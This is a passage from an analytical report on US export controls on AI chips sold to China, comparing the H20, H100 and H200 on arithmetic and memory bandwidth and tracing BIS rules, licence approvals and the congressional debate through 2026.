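In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and renamed its arithmetic measure total processing performance (TPP):

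TPP = trillion operations per second × bits per operation

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. Without it, companies could have bought many small chips instead of a few large ones. The strictest tier covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. BIS explained that chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for training, but it doesn't capture much of what makes a chip good at decode.

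### The H20 against the H100

The H20 uses the H100's architecture, adapted to US export limits, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Reports of the chip appeared in November 2023, within a month of the new rule.

The table compares the two chips at their rated speeds, using the first section's model with 70 billion 8-bit weights and Llama 3 70B's cache. Each conversation has 4,000 tokens.

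| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 296 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ridge point | 591 | 74 |
| Prefill of one prompt | 0.28 s | 1.9 s |
| Conversations that fit beside the weights | 7 | 19 |
| Decode, whole chip | 300 tokens per second | 800 tokens per second |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to process a prompt but generates 2.7 times as many tokens per second. These are calculated limits, not measurements, and the decode figures favor the H20 because the model barely fits on one H100. If an operator spread the model over many chips, the H20's lead in decode would shrink towards the 19 percent difference in bandwidth.

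The H100 outperforms the H20 on models with compressed caches. In the earlier example of Kimi K2.6 agents with 100,000 tokens of context, on the same assumptions, a group of 72 H100s could serve about 450 agents before running out of bandwidth. A group of 72 H20s has enough bandwidth for about 560 agents, but enough arithmetic capacity for only about 160 once prefill and attention are included. A forecaster or regulator who ranked the two chips by memory bandwidth would get the order wrong for this model.

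Chinese companies' orders for the H20 don't show that they preferred it to the H100, which they couldn't legally buy. According to heise online, these companies at first rejected NVIDIA's export chips, then reportedly ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models, which use the same kind of compression as Kimi K2.6. Some were probably also stocking up, because many observers expected the new administration to restrict the chip.

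### Controls on HBM and on the H20

BIS first controlled memory itself in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The limit applies to memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* gives the limit as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack about 11 millimetres on each side reaches that limit at roughly 240 gigabytes per second, and current stacks deliver about 1,000.

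Dividing by area makes it harder to evade the rule by selling more, smaller stacks. But the measure does not include capacity, so the rule treats 8-layer and 12-layer stacks alike.

BIS put its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into effect on 2 December 2024 but did not require compliance with most provisions until 31 December (BIS, 2024), and Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM that month. A larger gap was that the rule covered only HBM sold on its own, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy HBM stacks separately could still buy 96 gigabytes of HBM attached to an Nvidia H20 chip.

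The government closed that gap on 9 April 2025 by telling NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, not their ability to serve models. Fortune (2025) reports that the controls extended to AMD's MI308 and that NVIDIA expected to lose $5.5 billion.

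Manufacturers had no time to design around this requirement. Three months later, the administration assured NVIDIA it could resume H20 shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the current rule on chip sales to China, sets limits on both arithmetic and memory. BIS will review licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The presumption of denial still applies to chips that reach either limit.

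NVIDIA's H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is more narrowly under them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both limits.

The memory limit matters most for chips that don't exist yet. NVIDIA could halve the B200's arithmetic speed and keep its memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, much as it did with the H20. That chip would pass the arithmetic test but fail the memory test. The H200 needs no such redesign, and it has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20 and 20 percent more bandwidth. A group of 72 H200s could serve about 700 of the Kimi agents described above.

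BIS's definition of total DRAM bandwidth includes HBM and memory outside the processor's package, so a manufacturer can't escape the limit by switching to ordinary graphics memory. It excludes bandwidth to memory on other devices only if that bandwidth already counts as interconnect bandwidth. But the definition omits memory built into the processor itself, because that isn't DRAM. A chip like Groq's would therefore have a total DRAM bandwidth of zero, and its TPP of about 6,000 is also far below the limit. Such a chip would still be a poor way around the rule because its memory capacity is small.

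Exporters must also declare each chip's memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on either. This omission is notable because both affect how many agents a system can serve.

The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, which is equivalent to counting chips because every unit of a given chip has the same TPP. The American total includes all such shipments from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application, so it doesn't fall when American companies retire older chips. The cap applies to each product separately, so exporters can add together the allowances for several eligible chips.

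### Approvals and deliveries up to December 2026

BIS approved far more chips than China received. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that more than 879,000 had been approved. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

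If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would have about 4.2 million terabytes per second of bandwidth, or 6 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold since 2022. Under the assumptions above, they could serve roughly 9 million agents running Kimi K2.6. The sales cap would allow that many H200s to be sold only after American customers had bought about 1.8 million.

Deliveries of H200s to China were tiny for months. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that NVIDIA had not yet sold any there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, China began letting some H200s in under its own import licences. The United States allows ByteDance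 and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, most of which have to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). So the Chinese government, rather than the American limit on memory bandwidth, was the main reason deliveries stayed low.

BIS's newest rule again counts only arithmetic. It covers Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, which BIS (2026) describes as a way around the restrictions on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

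That threshold equals about 760 H200s or 200 GB300s. The H200s would have a combined memory bandwidth of 3,600 terabytes per second, and the GB300s only 1,600. A Chinese company that wants to serve long conversations without triggering the rule would therefore get more than twice the bandwidth by renting the older H200s. The H20 appears to fall outside the rule, because the rule covers only chips above the 2023 limits.

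### The dispute over selling memory-rich chips to China

Opponents of these sales worry about deployment as well as training. If memory limits how many agents a country can run, selling it chips with plenty of HBM lets its companies and military use AI more widely, even if those chips are poor for training. China's own HBM is several generations behind, so the HBM on these chips is the part Chinese manufacturers would find hardest to replace.

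The chips can also help with training through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and then learns from the ones that succeed. Writing the attempts is decode, which takes two operations per weight for each token, while learning from a token takes about six. If decode uses 10 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic and learning uses 40 percent, writing takes 57 percent of the total time when the developer trains on every token, and more when it discards some attempts. A Chinese laboratory could use H20s to write the attempts and keep its scarcer H800s for the learning. This argument is sound for models with ordinary attention but weaker for DeepSeek's, because the H20 soon reaches its arithmetic limit on them. It hardly matters for the H200, which is good at both jobs.

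Many in Congress share these worries. At a hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States but still warned against giving it more advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill from its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would require licences for certain chips (Roll Call (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes a draft of Mast's AI Overwatch Act that would require notice to Congress before sales of any chip at least as capable as the H20. That standard is hard to apply because the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but a seventh of its arithmetic performance.

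Supporters of selling chips to China argue that export controls hurt American companies and help their Chinese rivals. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reports. BIS acknowledged in its 2023 rule that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening. Supporters also argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Kessler defended the January rule by saying in a BIS statement that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

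Events in 2026 count against the dependence argument. On the day BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. By August, domestic chips led the Chinese market, according to James. Applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies would buy American hardware, but they can't become dependent on chips that their government keeps out.

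It is harder to tell whether the controls caused Chinese suppliers to grow. Huang's supporters can argue that Beijing learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American chips, and that the offer of H200s came too late. But Beijing also had its own reasons to favour domestic chips and might have done so without any controls. For now, its import policy has also delayed what opponents of the exports fear most, because chips that stay out of China's data centres can't serve anyone there.

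### What manufacturers designed around

| Restriction | What it measured | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | arithmetic and link speed | A800 within about a month, with slower links |
| October 2023 | arithmetic, and arithmetic per unit of area | H20 reported within a month, with less arithmetic |
| December 2024 | HBM bandwidth per unit of area | stockpiling, and HBM still sold attached to the H20 |
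| April 2025 | memory or link bandwidth at the H20's level | lifted after three months |
| January 2026 | arithmetic and total DRAM bandwidth | the H200 already qualified |

Both times that BIS rules let NVIDIA avoid controls by reducing one feature of a chip, the company did so within weeks. The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded both thresholds, so lowering the less valuable feature was enough. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip must instead be below both limits to qualify for the easier review. This is the better design for a threshold with several measures, and a future rule could extend it to memory capacity and link speed, which exporters already have to declare.

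A limit on memory bandwidth can become outdated even if chips don't change, because models' caches keep shrinking. BIS has said it expects to re-evaluate its numbers over time, and it would need to look at new models as well as new chips.

A laboratory can test whether a chip meets the rule's limits on arithmetic rate and memory without knowing who will use it. The January rule requires such a test before every export shipment. An independent laboratory based in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, chooses a sample from the batch and confirms that its arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed are no higher than the exporter declared. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, which makes an undisclosed redesign harder.

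Deployment is much harder to check under the same rule. Exporters have to list the remote users they expect in China and six other countries, describe how the buyer screens its customers, and confirm that the buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. They depend on the buyer for most of this information. Testing a chip in an American laboratory can't show which model it will run a year later, or even which country it will be in. Mast's committee says that NVIDIA proposed in its licence applications to rely on companies that may be fronts for smuggling.
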